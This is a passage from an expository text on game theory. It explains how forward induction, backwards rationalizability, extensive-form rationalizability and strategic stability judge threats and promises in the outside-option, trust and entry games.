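For instance, a player 1 who thinks L and R are equally likely expects 1.5 from going In and therefore stays Out, but plans to play T if the subgame is reached. Going In and then playing B never survives, because it yields at most 1. Player 2 can still play either L or R, and chooses L if she believes the probability of T after In is above 3/4.

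Out therefore survives Bernheim's test, and for more reasons than in the pure-strategy SPE. Player 1 can choose Out without planning to play B or being sure that player 2 will play R, as long as player 1 has enough doubt that player 2 will play L.

### Reading a move as evidence of beliefs

If players do not know each other's expectations, they can learn something about them from each other's moves. Bernheim shows this with a game from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Player 1 chooses l, m or r. Choosing l ends the game. After m or r, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two player 1 picked. Hammond gives a version in which both players always receive the same payoff:

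| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **l** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **m** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **r** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Hammond's version, player 1 first decides whether to end the game and, if it continues, chooses between m and r, but the argument is the same. Both (m,L) and (l,R) are equilibria. Player 1 never chooses r, which yields at most 1, because l yields 2. Player 1's best choice is m if she believes the probability of L is above 2/3, and l if she believes it is below. Player 2 can justify L by expecting m, and can justify R by being certain of l, since player 2's choice then makes no difference. Subgame rationalizability therefore leaves l and m for player 1, and L and R for player 2.

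Now suppose player 2 has to move. Player 1 has not chosen l, and no belief could justify r, so player 1 must have chosen m. Player 1 must also have thought L likely enough to make m worth the risk. Player 2's best reply to m is L, which eliminates R. Player 1 can work this out in advance and no longer has a reason to choose l. Only (m,L) remains, with a payoff of 3 for each player. In the outside-option game, the same step would eliminate R, because the only surviving strategy that begins with In continues with T. Bernheim left the idea informal, and Pearce turned it into a general procedure called extensive-form rationalizability.

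One can reach (m,L) more mechanically by deleting weakly dominated strategies. Once r is deleted, R is never better than L and is worse against m. Bernheim found this unsatisfactory because the result can depend on the order of deletion. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give an example with four strategies for one player and three for the other. Deleting both of player 1's weakly dominated strategies at once eventually leaves a single pair of strategies, while deleting only one of them first leaves two strategies for each player.

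Bernheim considered his own argument "fundamentally incompatible with an equilibrium orientation". In an equilibrium, the players' beliefs agree. If they are in the equilibrium (l,R), player 2 already knows that player 1 expects R, so player 2 cannot infer from an unexpected m that player 1 expected L, only that player 1 departed from the known plan. Player 2 can learn about player 1's expectations only if player 2 was uncertain about them to begin with. Hammond agrees that the inference makes much more sense under such uncertainty than when the players already hold equilibrium beliefs.

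The claim is only about the reasoning that leads to (m,L), which is still an equilibrium and which a theorist may have other grounds for preferring. Bernheim also considered restoring uncertainty within an equilibrium by supposing that player 1 might be one of several psychological types, some disposed to choose l. To get (m,L) every time, the theorist would have to give those types a probability of zero. Bernheim objected that this restriction would not follow from the equilibrium analysis, so the theorist would have to assume it separately.

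### Backwards rationalizability

Catonini and Penta deliberately leave out this kind of inference. They look for a concept that contains only the logic of backward induction and that also works when players move simultaneously or have private information. They call it backwards rationalizability, or backward rationalizability in the published version (2026).

The procedure deletes strategies in rounds. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal at every point of the game under some system of conjectures, one for each point. A player who observes something their earlier conjecture gave positive probability must update by Bayes' rule. At each point, the conjecture may give positive probability only to continuations of strategies that survived the previous round. These include continuations of strategies that would never have led to that point.

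R survives in the outside-option game because of this last provision. The first round deletes "In, then B", since Out is better, but B is still part of "Out, and B if In". When player 1 goes In, player 2 may therefore suppose that player 1 meant to stay Out, went In by accident and will now play B as planned.

Player 2 can hold this belief only after having been certain of Out. If player 2 had given In even a 1% probability, all of it must have been on "In, then T", the only surviving strategy that goes In. On seeing In, player 2 would then become certain of T and play L. So player 1 can go In expecting L and meet R only if player 2 had given In zero probability.

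Catonini and Penta prove that solving the game from the end gives the same possible behaviour from every point onwards. One finds the rationalizable strategies of each last subgame as if it were a separate game, moves back a step, keeps only strategies whose continuations survived, and applies rationalizability again. As in backward induction, the earlier play that leads to a subgame never changes the predictions for it.

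### How it differs from subgame perfection

When players see all earlier moves and there are no relevant ties, backwards rationalizability gives the SPE. With simultaneous moves, it can also allow strategies outside the SPE, even if the SPE is unique. Suppose player 1 can take a payoff of 4, leaving player 2 with nothing, or go In and play the game with strategies c to h. That game's only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 2.75, so player 1 stays out in the only SPE. Under backwards rationalizability, c, d, f and g survive in the subgame. If player 1 believes that player 2 will play g with probability at least 2/3, the expected payoff from c is at least 4, so player 1 may go In.

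This player 1 is counting on player 2 to be mistaken. Choosing g is worthwhile for player 2 only if he thinks player 1 is at least as likely to play d as c. But player 1 would not go In on purpose to play d, which yields at most 3. So a player 2 who chooses g must have been certain that player 1 would stay out, and must think that a player 1 who has gone In by accident will play d.

Catonini and Penta also show that their concept is closer to equilibrium than this example suggests. The surviving strategies are exactly those that players could use in some equilibrium if they could have private types that differ in beliefs but not in payoffs. In the example, one type of player 1 goes In and expects to meet a type of player 2 who plans g. That type of player 2 expects a type of player 1 who stays out and would play d. All the types know what each type does, but they disagree about which types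 they are facing.

### Belief in future rationality, and what a surprise means

Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*, describes the reasoning behind these predictions. At every stage, a player believes that the opponents will choose rationally from then on, that the opponents believe this about the others, and so on. Perea calls this common belief in future rationality. It does not restrict how a player explains past moves. Bonanno credits Perea with showing that this condition characterizes an earlier backwards procedure, and with introducing backward dominance, an algorithm that deletes strictly dominated strategies. Asheim (2022) notes in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* that common belief in future rationality also leads to the backward-induction outcome in perfect-information games without relevant ties.

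The textbook *Sequential Games* motivates a closely related concept by treating surprises as mistakes. A surprised player considers that the opponent may have slipped in carrying out a plan, and expects no further slips. Catonini and Penta's concept permits this explanation but does not require it, as another of their examples shows. Player 2 can end the game for a payoff of 4 or give player 1 the move. Player 1 can then end it with payoffs of (3,5) or continue, in which case both choose simultaneously:

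| After player 1 continues | Player 2 plays w | Player 2 plays m | Player 2 plays e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays n** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 1, 2 | 8, 0 | 8, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays s** | 0, 0 | 9, 2 | 9, 3 |

Suppose player 2 gives player 1 the move, certain that player 1 will take the 3, but player 1 continues. If player 1 continued by mistake, the plan for the table was n or c, because a player 1 who thought s was best would have expected at least 4.5 and continued on purpose. Player 2 does better with w than with m against n and c. If player 1 continued deliberately, player 1 must have been aiming for more than 3, which rules out n. Player 2 does better with e than with m against c and s.

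Player 2 therefore has no reason to choose m under either explanation alone. But player 2 may think it equally likely that player 1 slipped and will play n or that player 1 continued deliberately and will play s. In that case, m yields 2 on average, while the other actions yield 1.5. Backwards rationalizability allows m because a player may be unsure whether a surprising move was a mistake.

### Which promises these concepts accept

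Under all of these concepts, a promise is acceptable if keeping it is optimal from that point on under some surviving conjecture. Player 2's promise to return a share fails when taking yields more, and so does player 3's promise of a reward. In the game with strategies c to h, player 2 might want to lure player 1 in by promising h, which combined with e would give player 1 a payoff of 6. That promise also fails, because h is player 2's worst action whatever player 1 does.

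When a player is indifferent between keeping and breaking a promise, planning to do either is acceptable. In the version of the trust game where player 2 gets 2 from either reply, player 1 may trust because a return seems likely and then lose everything. Subgame perfection excludes this combination because player 1's expectation is wrong.

Player 1's plan to play B after going In is also acceptable. It is a best response to R, and these concepts do not require that going In make sense for someone who intended to play B.

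The two incumbents' promise to fight together after player 1 enters their market also passes. Each incumbent gets 1 if both fight and 2 if both accommodate, and all three players get nothing if only one incumbent fights. Fighting is therefore optimal for an incumbent who thinks the other will fight with probability at least 2/3. But each may now misjudge the other, so one may fight while the other accommodates.

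Player 1's decision to enter can depend on whether the incumbents seem likely to act alike. Entry yields 3 if both accommodate and 0 otherwise, while staying out yields 2. Suppose player 1 thinks each incumbent will accommodate with probability 3/4. If their choices are independent, both accommodate with probability 9/16, so entry yields about 1.7 on average and player 1 stays out. If they always do the same thing, entry yields 2.25 on average and player 1 enters. Bernheim allowed only independent conjectures, arguing that separate choices cannot affect each other. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that player 1 may still expect the choices to be correlated, because one rational player's choice would be evidence of how rational players think.

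Catonini and Penta have a variant of their concept in which players predict some opponents correctly and may be wrong about others. If everyone predicts everyone else correctly, the result is the set of pure-strategy SPE, and if nobody does, it is backwards rationalizability. Suppose the incumbents know each other's plans but player 1 does not know theirs. Then the incumbents either both fight or both accommodate, but player 1 may enter expecting them to accommodate and find them fighting.

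## Extensive-form rationalizability and inference from past moves

In the outside-option game, Bernheim's concept, backwards rationalizability and subgame perfection all allow player 1 to stay out while planning to play B after going In. The standard ways of strengthening subgame perfection do not rule this out. Battigalli complains that three of them, sequential, perfect and proper equilibrium, "fail to eliminate intuitively incredible threats, or promises".

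Proper equilibrium illustrates the problem. It assumes that players make larger mistakes, those that lower their payoff more, far less often than smaller ones. If player 2 plans to play R, player 1 gets 2 from Out, 1 from going In and playing B, and 0 from going In and playing T. Going In and playing B is the smaller mistake, so a player 2 who sees In should expect B, and R remains the best reply. The equilibrium in which player 1 stays out is therefore proper.

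These concepts let player 2 treat In as an accident. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, argued that the information players have in a game with successive moves often rules out "unreasonable" Nash equilibria. His concept, extensive-form rationalizability (EFR), requires players to explain each other's moves as rational choices whenever they can. When player 2 sees In, she therefore has to ask what player 1 could have hoped to gain by it.

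### The strongest hypothesis that fits

Pearce defined EFR as a procedure that deletes strategies in rounds. Battigalli found this definition hard to interpret and restated it as restrictions on what players believe as the game proceeds.

Each player has a consistent updating system, which gives a conjecture about the opponents' strategies at every information set where the player might have to move. The conjecture must be consistent with the moves that led there, and the player must keep it until an observation contradicts it. The outside-option game shows why players must not change their conjectures without evidence. Suppose player 1 expects L and goes In to play T, but then switches to expecting R and plays B before player 2 has moved. Each choice is best given what player 1 believes at the time, but together they yield at most 1, while Out would have yielded 2.

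A strategy is individually rational if, under some consistent updating system, it is a best response at every information set that the strategy itself does not rule out. It can specify any action at the others. If player 1 chooses Out, what they would do after In therefore doesn't have to be a best response, and EFR treats "Out, and B if In" and "Out, and T if In" alike.

Battigalli then defines a series of hypotheses about how people play:

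- R(0) contains every strategy.
- R(1) contains the individually rational strategies.
- R(2) contains the strategies that are optimal for a player who believes that the opponents are using strategies in R(1), at every information set that such strategies could have led to.
- R(3) contains the strategies that are optimal for a player who believes in R(2) wherever it fits the observed moves, and in R(1) wherever only R(1) fits.

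The series continues in the same way. Each set lies inside the one before it, and in a finite game the sets stop shrinking after a finite number of rounds. The remaining strategies are the extensive-form rationalizable ones.

A player thus always holds the strongest hypothesis that the observed moves allow. If an opponent makes a move that no strategy in R(3) prescribes, the player assumes the opponent's strategy is in R(2) rather than considering every strategy possible. Game theorists call this the best rationalization principle, which Battigalli proposed in *Strategic Rationality Orderings* (1996).

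Battigalli proves that R(*n*) contains exactly the strategies that survive *n* rounds of Pearce's procedure. The restatement also clarifies what EFR assumes. Common knowledge of rationality is not enough, because the players must also share the whole series of fallback hypotheses. However, they need to share this theory only at the start of the game, and a surprising move may end their agreement. Critics had accused EFR of assuming common knowledge of rationality throughout the game, even at points that rational players would never reach.

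### Solving the outside-option game

Player 1 can take a sure 2 or go In, after which (T,L) gives (3,1), (B,R) gives (1,3), and the other two combinations give nothing. The hypotheses shrink as follows:

| Hypothesis | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R(0) | Out; In, then T; In, then B | L; R |
| R(1) | Out; In, then T | L; R |
| R(2) | Out; In, then T | L |
| R(3) | In, then T | L |

The first round eliminates player 1's plan of going In and then playing B, because Out is always better. Player 1's other plans and both of player 2's actions remain, since each is optimal under some conjecture.

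In the second round, player 2 has to explain In with a strategy from R(1). Only "In, then T" qualifies, so player 2 expects T and plays L. Player 1's strategies do not change in this round, because player 1 has assumed only that player 2 is rational, and player 1 may still expect R. In the third round, player 1 also assumes that player 2 explains In as a rational choice. Player 1 then expects L and chooses In for a payoff of 3.

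The equilibrium (Out B, R) fails because player 2 can no longer expect B after In. Unlike backwards rationalizability, extensive-form rationalizability requires player 2's conjecture after In to give positive probability to some complete strategy that plays In, and the only rational strategy that does so continues with T.

The two concepts differ in how they explain an unexpected move. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) contrasts forward induction with a principle of parsimony, under which an observer assumes that players departed from their strategies only where necessary to explain how play reached its current position. If player 1's strategy was "Out, and B if In", one departure is enough to explain In, so player 2 should still expect B. But the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing, because a past deviation may indicate that another will follow, in this case to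 T.

How much player 2 can learn from In depends on what player 1 gave up. Changing only player 1's payoff from Out gives these results:

| Player 1's payoff from Out | Player 1's surviving strategies | Player 2's surviving strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/4 | In, then T; In, then B | L; R |
| Between 3/4 and 1 | Out; In, then T; In, then B | L; R |
| Between 1 and 3 | In, then T | L |
| Above 3 | Out | L; R |

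If Out pays less than 1, a player 1 who expects R can reasonably go In and play B, so going In does not show which equilibrium player 1 is aiming for. If Out pays more than 3, no belief could justify going In. If player 1 goes In anyway, player 2 has to fall back on R(0) and may expect B.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) shows that the inference also depends on player 1's memory. In its example, a firm can pay 2 to enter a market, after which it and the incumbent simultaneously choose between a niche and the main segment. Normally, entry signals that the firm expects the incumbent to take the niche. But a firm that does not remember giving up 2 has no reason to aim for more than 2, so this inference no longer holds if a pill can make the firm forget that it entered and chance is likely enough to select a version of the game with no entry decision.

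Extensive-form rationalizability can test a promise against its maker's past behaviour only if the maker has already moved. Suppose the two incumbents have promised each other to fight, and player 1 enters their market. The incumbents learn that player 1 thinks they will probably both accommodate, but each can disagree and still expect the other to fight, so their promise survives.

### When the inference keeps player 1 out

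The inference from In helps player 1 in the outside-option game, but it can also hurt the player who moves. In the earlier game with strategies c to h, player 1 can take 4 or go In, where c yields 5 against g, e yields 6 against h, and nothing else yields more than 3. The hypotheses about player 1 shrink as follows:

| Hypothesis | Player 1's strategies | Could player 1 have gone In? |
|---|---|---|
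| R(0) | Out; In with c, d or e | Yes |
| R(1) | Out; In with c or e | Yes |
| R(2) | Out; In with c | Yes |
| R(3) | Out | No |

The procedure first eliminates going In with d, because it yields less than the sure 4. Going In with e is rational only if player 1 expects h, and a rational player 2 never plays h. So if player 1 goes In, the strongest hypothesis that fits the move is R(2), and player 2 expects c. Player 2's best reply to c is f, which yields 3, while g yields 1. Player 1 foresees this and takes the 4.

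Player 2's promise to play g is acceptable under backwards rationalizability, where player 2 can still expect d, but not under EFR. Player 1 could hope to benefit from the promise only by playing c, and once player 2 realizes this, they would rather play f.

### The backward-induction outcome, with different plans

In perfect-information games without relevant ties, every combination of extensive-form rationalizable strategies leads to the same terminal node as the SPE, even though EFR and backward induction interpret past moves very differently. This result has become known as Battigalli's theorem (Guarino, 2023, *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*). Battigalli's proof uses properties of strategic stability, an equilibrium refinement, and he was not aware of a more intuitive proof.

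Only the outcome has to be the same. Battigalli takes an example from Philip Reny in which EFR and the SPE give player 2 different plans. The following payoffs produce the same pattern. Two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game:

| Decision | Who decides | Payoffs from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| First | Player 1 | 3, 4 |
| Second | Player 2 | 0, 2 |
| Third | Player 1 | 2, 1 |
| Fourth | Player 2 | 1, 3 |

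If nobody stops, the payoffs are (4,0). By backward induction, player 2 stops at the fourth decision, because 3 is better than 0. Player 1 therefore stops at the third, player 2 at the second, and player 1 at the first. In the SPE, both players stop whenever they can, so the game ends immediately with (3,4).

Under EFR, if player 2 has to make the second decision, player 2 asks why player 1 gave up 3. If player 1 planned to stop at the third decision, player 1 could get at most 2. Player 1 must therefore be hoping for the 4 at the end and expecting player 2 to continue at the fourth decision. Player 2 would never do this, but can take advantage of player 1's mistake. If player 1 is going to continue at the third decision, player 2 can get 3 by continuing now and stopping at the fourth, but only 2 by stopping now. Player 2 therefore plans to continue at the second decision, whereas in the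 SPE player 2 stops there.

Player 1 still ends the game immediately, since continuing would yield at most 2 against this plan. But each theory predicts a different response from player 2 if player 1 continued. Under EFR, player 2 in effect assumes that player 1 has believed an empty promise to play on to the end.

### Strong belief

EFR specifies what players believe at each point, but Battigalli's definition describes these beliefs only through sets of strategies. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) describe the players' reasoning directly. In their definition, a player strongly believes something if the player is certain of it at the start and remains certain as long as the observed moves do not contradict it. They compare such a belief to a working hypothesis.

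In their model, each player has a strategy and an epistemic type. The type specifies what the player would believe, at every point of the game, about the other players' strategies and types. Because the others' types also specify beliefs, a player's type includes beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. A player is rational if their strategy is optimal, given their beliefs, at every point it allows play to reach.

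The reasoning behind EFR is called rationality and common strong belief in rationality. It builds up in steps:

1. Every player is rational.
2. Every player also strongly believes that the others are rational.
3. Every player also strongly believes that the others are rational and strongly believe that their own opponents are rational.

Further steps follow the same pattern. If the model contains every set of beliefs that a player could hold, the strategies consistent with all the steps are exactly the extensive-form rationalizable ones. The first few steps are enough for the outside-option game. Player 2 is rational and strongly believes that player 1 is rational, so player 2 plays L. Player 1 goes In if player 1 is rational and expects player 2 to reason this way.

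Players have to hold each of these beliefs separately, because a strong belief in something specific does not imply a strong belief in something more general. In the game with four decisions, player 2 might strongly believe that player 1 will stop at the first. If player 1 continues, this belief is refuted and no longer restricts what player 2 thinks. Player 2 could then conclude that player 1 is irrational and will stop at the third decision, in which case player 2 should stop at the second. To rule this out, player 2 must also strongly believe that player 1 is rational, a belief that continuing at the first decision does not refute. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, makes the same point about a closely related procedure, in which strategies eliminated in earlier rounds could return if players strongly believed only the latest hypothesis.

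Battigalli and Siniscalchi use strong belief to make explicit what different versions of forward induction assume about how players revise their beliefs. Different assumptions lead to different solution concepts, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi do not present EFR as the right notion of forward induction.

### When everyone takes some beliefs for granted

The link between strong belief and EFR depends on the model containing every possible belief. In the outside-option game, player 2 can explain In only if player 1 could have expected L, and real players may have reason to think that nobody would expect it.

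Hammond observes that if expectations in a subgame depend on what players gave up to get there, a description of the subgame alone leaves out important information. The same is true of the whole game, which is presumably part of some larger one. Players arrive with a history and customs that may affect what they consider possible.

Battigalli and Friedenberg (2009), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, describe a society where everyone takes it for granted that people drive on the right and want to avoid accidents. If Ann sees Bob driving on the left, she can't explain this by supposing that he expects her to drive on the left too, because it is obvious to everyone that she won't. She has to conclude that he is irrational.

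In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) apply the idea to the outside-option game, with Bob as player 1 and Ann as player 2. By a "lady's choice" convention, everyone expects a woman in such a situation to go for her best payoff, which here means playing R, and everyone takes this expectation for granted. Any rational player 1 must then stay out, since going In yields at most 1 against R. If player 1 goes In anyway, player 2 cannot explain the move as rational, because she cannot conceive of a player 1 who expects L. She can then expect B and play R.

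The doubtful promise to play B is therefore believable again. As under EFR, player 2 would explain In as a rational choice if possible, but the convention rules out the only such explanation. The convention restricts only what players expect, so player 2 could also respond to In by expecting T and planning L. Player 1 would then be wrong to stay out, but would not discover the mistake after staying out.

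Oddly, allowing more beliefs can therefore eliminate an outcome. Under the convention, (2,2) is consistent with common strong belief in rationality. If we also allow player 1 to expect L, In has a rational explanation, player 2 has to accept it, and (2,2) is ruled out.

### Extensive-form best response sets

Battigalli and Friedenberg then ask which strategies forward induction allows when the theorist does not know what the players take for granted. Their answer is the extensive-form best response set, which consists of a set of strategies for each player. For every strategy in a player's set, there must be beliefs that satisfy three conditions:

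- The strategy is optimal under these beliefs at every point it can reach.
- The player strongly believes that the opponent is using a strategy from the opponent's set.
- Every other strategy that is optimal under the same beliefs is also in the player's set.

They prove that, whatever the players take for granted, the strategies consistent with common strong belief in rationality form such a set. In the other direction, every nonempty set of this kind describes the strategies that are consistent with it in some context. EFR always gives one of these sets. The outside-option game has three:

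| Player 1 | Player 2 | A context that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| In, then T | L | Players consider every belief possible (EFR) |
| Out | L; R | Everyone expects player 2 to play R |
| Out | R | Everyone expects R, and also expects player 2 to believe in B after In |

A set containing both Out and "In, then T" for player 1, and both L and R for player 2, does not qualify, because player 2 would have to conclude from In that player 1 is playing "In, then T", and could not then justify R.

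The condition on other optimal strategies is needed because an opponent may use them to explain a surprising move. A simplified version of one of Battigalli and Friedenberg's examples shows how. Player 1 can take 2 or go In and choose U, M or D, while player 2 simultaneously chooses L or C. The players get these payoffs:

| After In | L | C |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
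| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Taking 2 is optimal only for a player 1 who thinks L and C are equally likely, and this player would do just as well going In with U or M. Player 2 can therefore explain In as a rational choice of U or M, and C is the best reply to both. But if player 1 can be sure of C, going In with M yields 4. Without the third condition, a theorist could leave U and M out of player 1's set. Player 2 could then respond to In by expecting D, and taking 2 would wrongly seem consistent with forward induction.

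Directed rationalizability can produce the same sets. It starts from a restriction on what players believe about each other's strategies, then applies EFR's reasoning within it. A non-binding agreement can serve as the restriction.

### A sound promise that context can undermine

Context can also make players doubt a promise that its maker would gain by keeping. Battigalli and Friedenberg give an example with this structure. Player 1 can stop the game with payoffs of (2,2) or let player 2 decide. Player 2 can stop with, say, (1,1), or return the move to player 1, who then chooses between (3,3) and (0,0).

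Player 1 could promise to choose (3,3). Keeping this promise is better for both players, and SPE and EFR both predict that player 2 will rely on it and each player will get 3. But suppose everyone takes it for granted that player 2 would stop. A rational player 1 then has to take the 2. If player 1 lets player 2 decide anyway, player 2 must conclude that player 1 is irrational and might choose (0,0). Stopping is then reasonable for player 2, just as everyone expected. The outcome (2,2) is therefore consistent with common strong belief in rationality, although it is not the SPE outcome.

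Under Perea's common belief in future rationality, player 2 would still believe the promise, because player 2 would expect player 1 to prefer 3 to 0 whatever player 1 had done before. Strong belief in rationality covers past and future moves together, so after a single move that player 2 cannot explain as rational, player 2 can stop expecting any of player 1's later moves to be rational.

It also matters who makes the promise. In another version of the game, a third player makes the last choice, and all three players prefer the outcome reached when everyone cooperates. If player 2 judges the other two independently, a strange move by player 1 is no reason to doubt the third player. Player 2 therefore relies on the promise, player 1 anticipates this, and only the backward-induction outcome remains. But if player 2 holds the single hypothesis that both of the others are rational, player 1's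 move can refute it. Player 2 may then doubt the third player too, and the outcome in which player 1 stops becomes possible again.

Context cannot make every promise credible. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that in two-player perfect-information games without relevant ties, every nonempty extensive-form best response set leads to the outcome of some pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The strategies in the set must also be optimal under some beliefs at every point they can reach. In the original trust game, player 2 gets 3 from taking and 2 from returning, so no convention can make the promise to return a share credible. The incumbent's threat to fight in Selten's market example is not credible for the same reason.

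Some contexts are also incompatible with forward induction. Suppose everyone took it for granted that player 2 is certain from the start that player 1 will go In and play B. No rational player would choose that strategy, so player 2 could not also believe that player 1 is rational, and no strategies would be consistent with common strong belief in rationality.

EFR's clear prediction for the outside-option game therefore requires both that players try to explain each other's moves and that they consider it possible that player 1 expected L. The second assumption seems reasonable for people who know nothing about each other, but less so for people who share a strong custom about who gives way.

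### Risk and caution

EFR also assumes that players know their opponents' attitudes to risk, since payoffs represent these as well as how the players rank the outcomes. Guarino drops this assumption and supposes only that players know each other's rankings. A strategy is then sequentially rational if it is optimal for some consistent beliefs and some payoffs that respect the player's ranking. Applying this idea repeatedly gives an ordinal version of EFR, which Guarino proves still selects the backward-induction outcome in perfect-information games without relevant ties.

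Solving the outside-option game requires only the rankings. Whatever player 1's attitude to risk, player 1 prefers the sure outcome of Out to any outcome of going In and playing B. So player 2 can still infer T from In, and player 1 prefers (T,L) to Out. Guarino suggests that experimenters could use the ordinal concept to test whether people's choices fit forward induction without first measuring their attitudes to risk.

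De Vito studies players who are cautious as well as rational. A cautious player never completely rules out any strategy of the opponent, but may consider some strategies infinitely more likely than others. To represent this, De Vito uses infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Players apply a cautious version of strong belief at every level of the hierarchy. This results in prudent rationalizability, which Heifetz and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a procedure for deleting strategies. De Vito shows that it leaves exactly the strategies that survive repeated deletion of all weakly dominated ones.

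Caution can make a player unwilling to rely on a promise. Suppose that in the trust game, player 2 gets 2 from either reply, and player 1 gets 1 from a returned share, the same as from keeping. EFR allows player 1 to trust if certain of a return. Under prudent rationalizability, player 1 keeps, because trusting cannot gain more than the 1 and might lose it. But if a returned share is worth 2 to player 1, even a cautious player 1 may trust if a return seems likely enough.

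## Equilibrium refinements based on forward induction

Extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) eliminates the strategy Out in the outside-option game without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. Other theorists use forward induction to test an equilibrium. They suppose that the players expect it and ask what the others would infer about a player's plans if that player deviated. The equilibrium fails if the others would then respond in a way that makes the deviation profitable.

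In the outside-option game, player 1 can take a sure 2 or go In, after which (T,L) gives (3,1), (B,R) gives (1,3), and the other combinations give both players 0. Forward induction counts against the equilibrium (Out B, R), because player 1 would not give up 2 to get 1 from playing B. But as Bernheim objected, player 1 already knows in this equilibrium that player 2 will play R, so going In looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to get 3. An equilibrium refinement therefore has to explain why player 2 should not treat In as a mistake.

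### Strategic stability

*On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) asks which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. It lists three conditions a solution seems to need: backward induction, iterated dominance (deleting dominated strategies should not upset the solution) and invariance (redrawing the game tree without changing the players' real options should not affect the solution).

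They apply these conditions to sets of equilibria, because a single equilibrium cannot always meet such demands. Hillas and Kohlberg explain why with a game from the 1986 paper:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays T** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays M** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 always does best with T, and player 2 is then indifferent between L and R. Deleting B makes L the safer choice for player 2, since L is better against M. Deleting M instead makes R the safer choice. Both deletions are legitimate, so the solution has to include both (T,L) and (T,R).

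Kohlberg and Mertens define stability using small mistakes, which they model by forcing each player to use every strategy with at least some tiny probability. A closed set of equilibria is stable if every game perturbed slightly in this way has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no closed proper subset has this property.

The Out equilibria of the outside-option game fail this test. Suppose player 1 must play "In, then T" at least 1% of the time and "In, then B" at least 0.1% of the time. Player 1 never plays B more often than required, because Out is better. So when player 1 goes In, T is at least ten times as likely as B, and player 2's better reply is L. If player 2 almost always plays L, player 1 gets almost 3 from T and no longer plays Out. The perturbed game therefore has no equilibrium near Out. In the equilibrium where player 1 goes In and plays T against L, each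 player would lose by switching alone. This equilibrium therefore survives every small perturbation and forms the only stable set.

Out is allowed under proper equilibrium because only one suitable pattern of mistakes is needed to support an equilibrium, while a stable set has to be robust to every pattern. Under stability, player 2 may still think In was a mistake, but Out has to hold whichever mistake she thinks more likely.

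Stability does not rule out the other doubtful promises. The two incumbents who have promised each other to fight an entrant would each lose by accommodating alone, even with small mistakes, so their equilibrium is stable by itself. In the trust game where player 2 gets 2 from either reply, no mistake by player 1 gives player 2 a reason to prefer one reply to the other, so both (trust, return) and (keep, take) are stable.

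The original definition also had technical faults. Hillas and Kohlberg report an example by Faruk Gul in which a stable set does not give the same outcome as the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE). Mertens later developed a more demanding family of definitions that avoids this. According to Wolitzky, theorists now seldom apply stability directly, but it inspired many later refinements.

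### Forward induction from a redrawn tree

The invariance condition leads to the same conclusion about Out by a different argument. Player 1 could always decide by a private lottery, so listing one such lottery as a separate option should not matter. Suppose that player 1 first either takes Out or continues. If player 1 continues, the options are T, B and a lottery X, which takes Out with probability 3/4 and plays T with probability 1/4. Player 2 chooses L or R without seeing which of these three options player 1 chose.

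| After player 1 continues | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **X** | 2.25, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Player 1 does better with X than with B, whichever reply player 2 chooses. Without B, player 2 does better with L, and player 1 then does best with T. The subgame's only equilibrium is therefore (T,L), which gives player 1 a payoff of 3, so the only SPE has player 1 going In. Ordinary subgame perfection now eliminates Out without any explicit appeal to what In signals.

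Hillas and Kohlberg work through a game with the same structure, and report that invariance and backward induction together gave the results of forward induction in every example they examined. They think invariance should not be controversial, but admit that some people dispute it. One reason to doubt it is that the lottery changes what player 2 knows when she moves. In the original tree, she moves only after player 1 has definitely given up the payoff of 2, while here player 1 may still receive it from the lottery. Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, says it is up to the doubters to show which redrawing of the tree affects the reasoning.

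### Van Damme's criterion

Van Damme (1989), in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction*, argued that stability does not fully capture the logic of forward induction. He proposed a minimal requirement for generic two-player games in which one player chooses between an outside option and a further game. If exactly one equilibrium of the further game gives this player more than the outside option, the only plausible outcome is that this player enters the further game and both players play that equilibrium.

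In the outside-option game, the three equilibria after In are worth 3, 1 and 3/4 to player 1. Only the first beats the sure 2, so Out fails. To show that stability can miss such cases, van Damme used a game in which player 1 can again take (2,2) or go In, but player 2 has three replies:

| After In | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

After In, (U,L) is an equilibrium worth 3 to player 1. The other two equilibria involve randomization and are worth 1.5 to player 1. Van Damme's criterion therefore implies that player 1 should go In and player 2 should expect U.

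But some of the equilibria in which player 1 stays out form a stable set. In these, player 2 mixes L and C, giving each a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so neither U nor D is worth more than 2. U is as good as Out when L has probability 2/3, and D is as good as Out when L has probability 1/3. If player 1's mistakes make D too common for player 2 to keep mixing, there is a nearby equilibrium in which player 1 chooses U on purpose just often enough to make player 2 indifferent between L and C again. If the mistakes make U too common, there is a nearby equilibrium in which player 1 sometimes chooses D on purpose.

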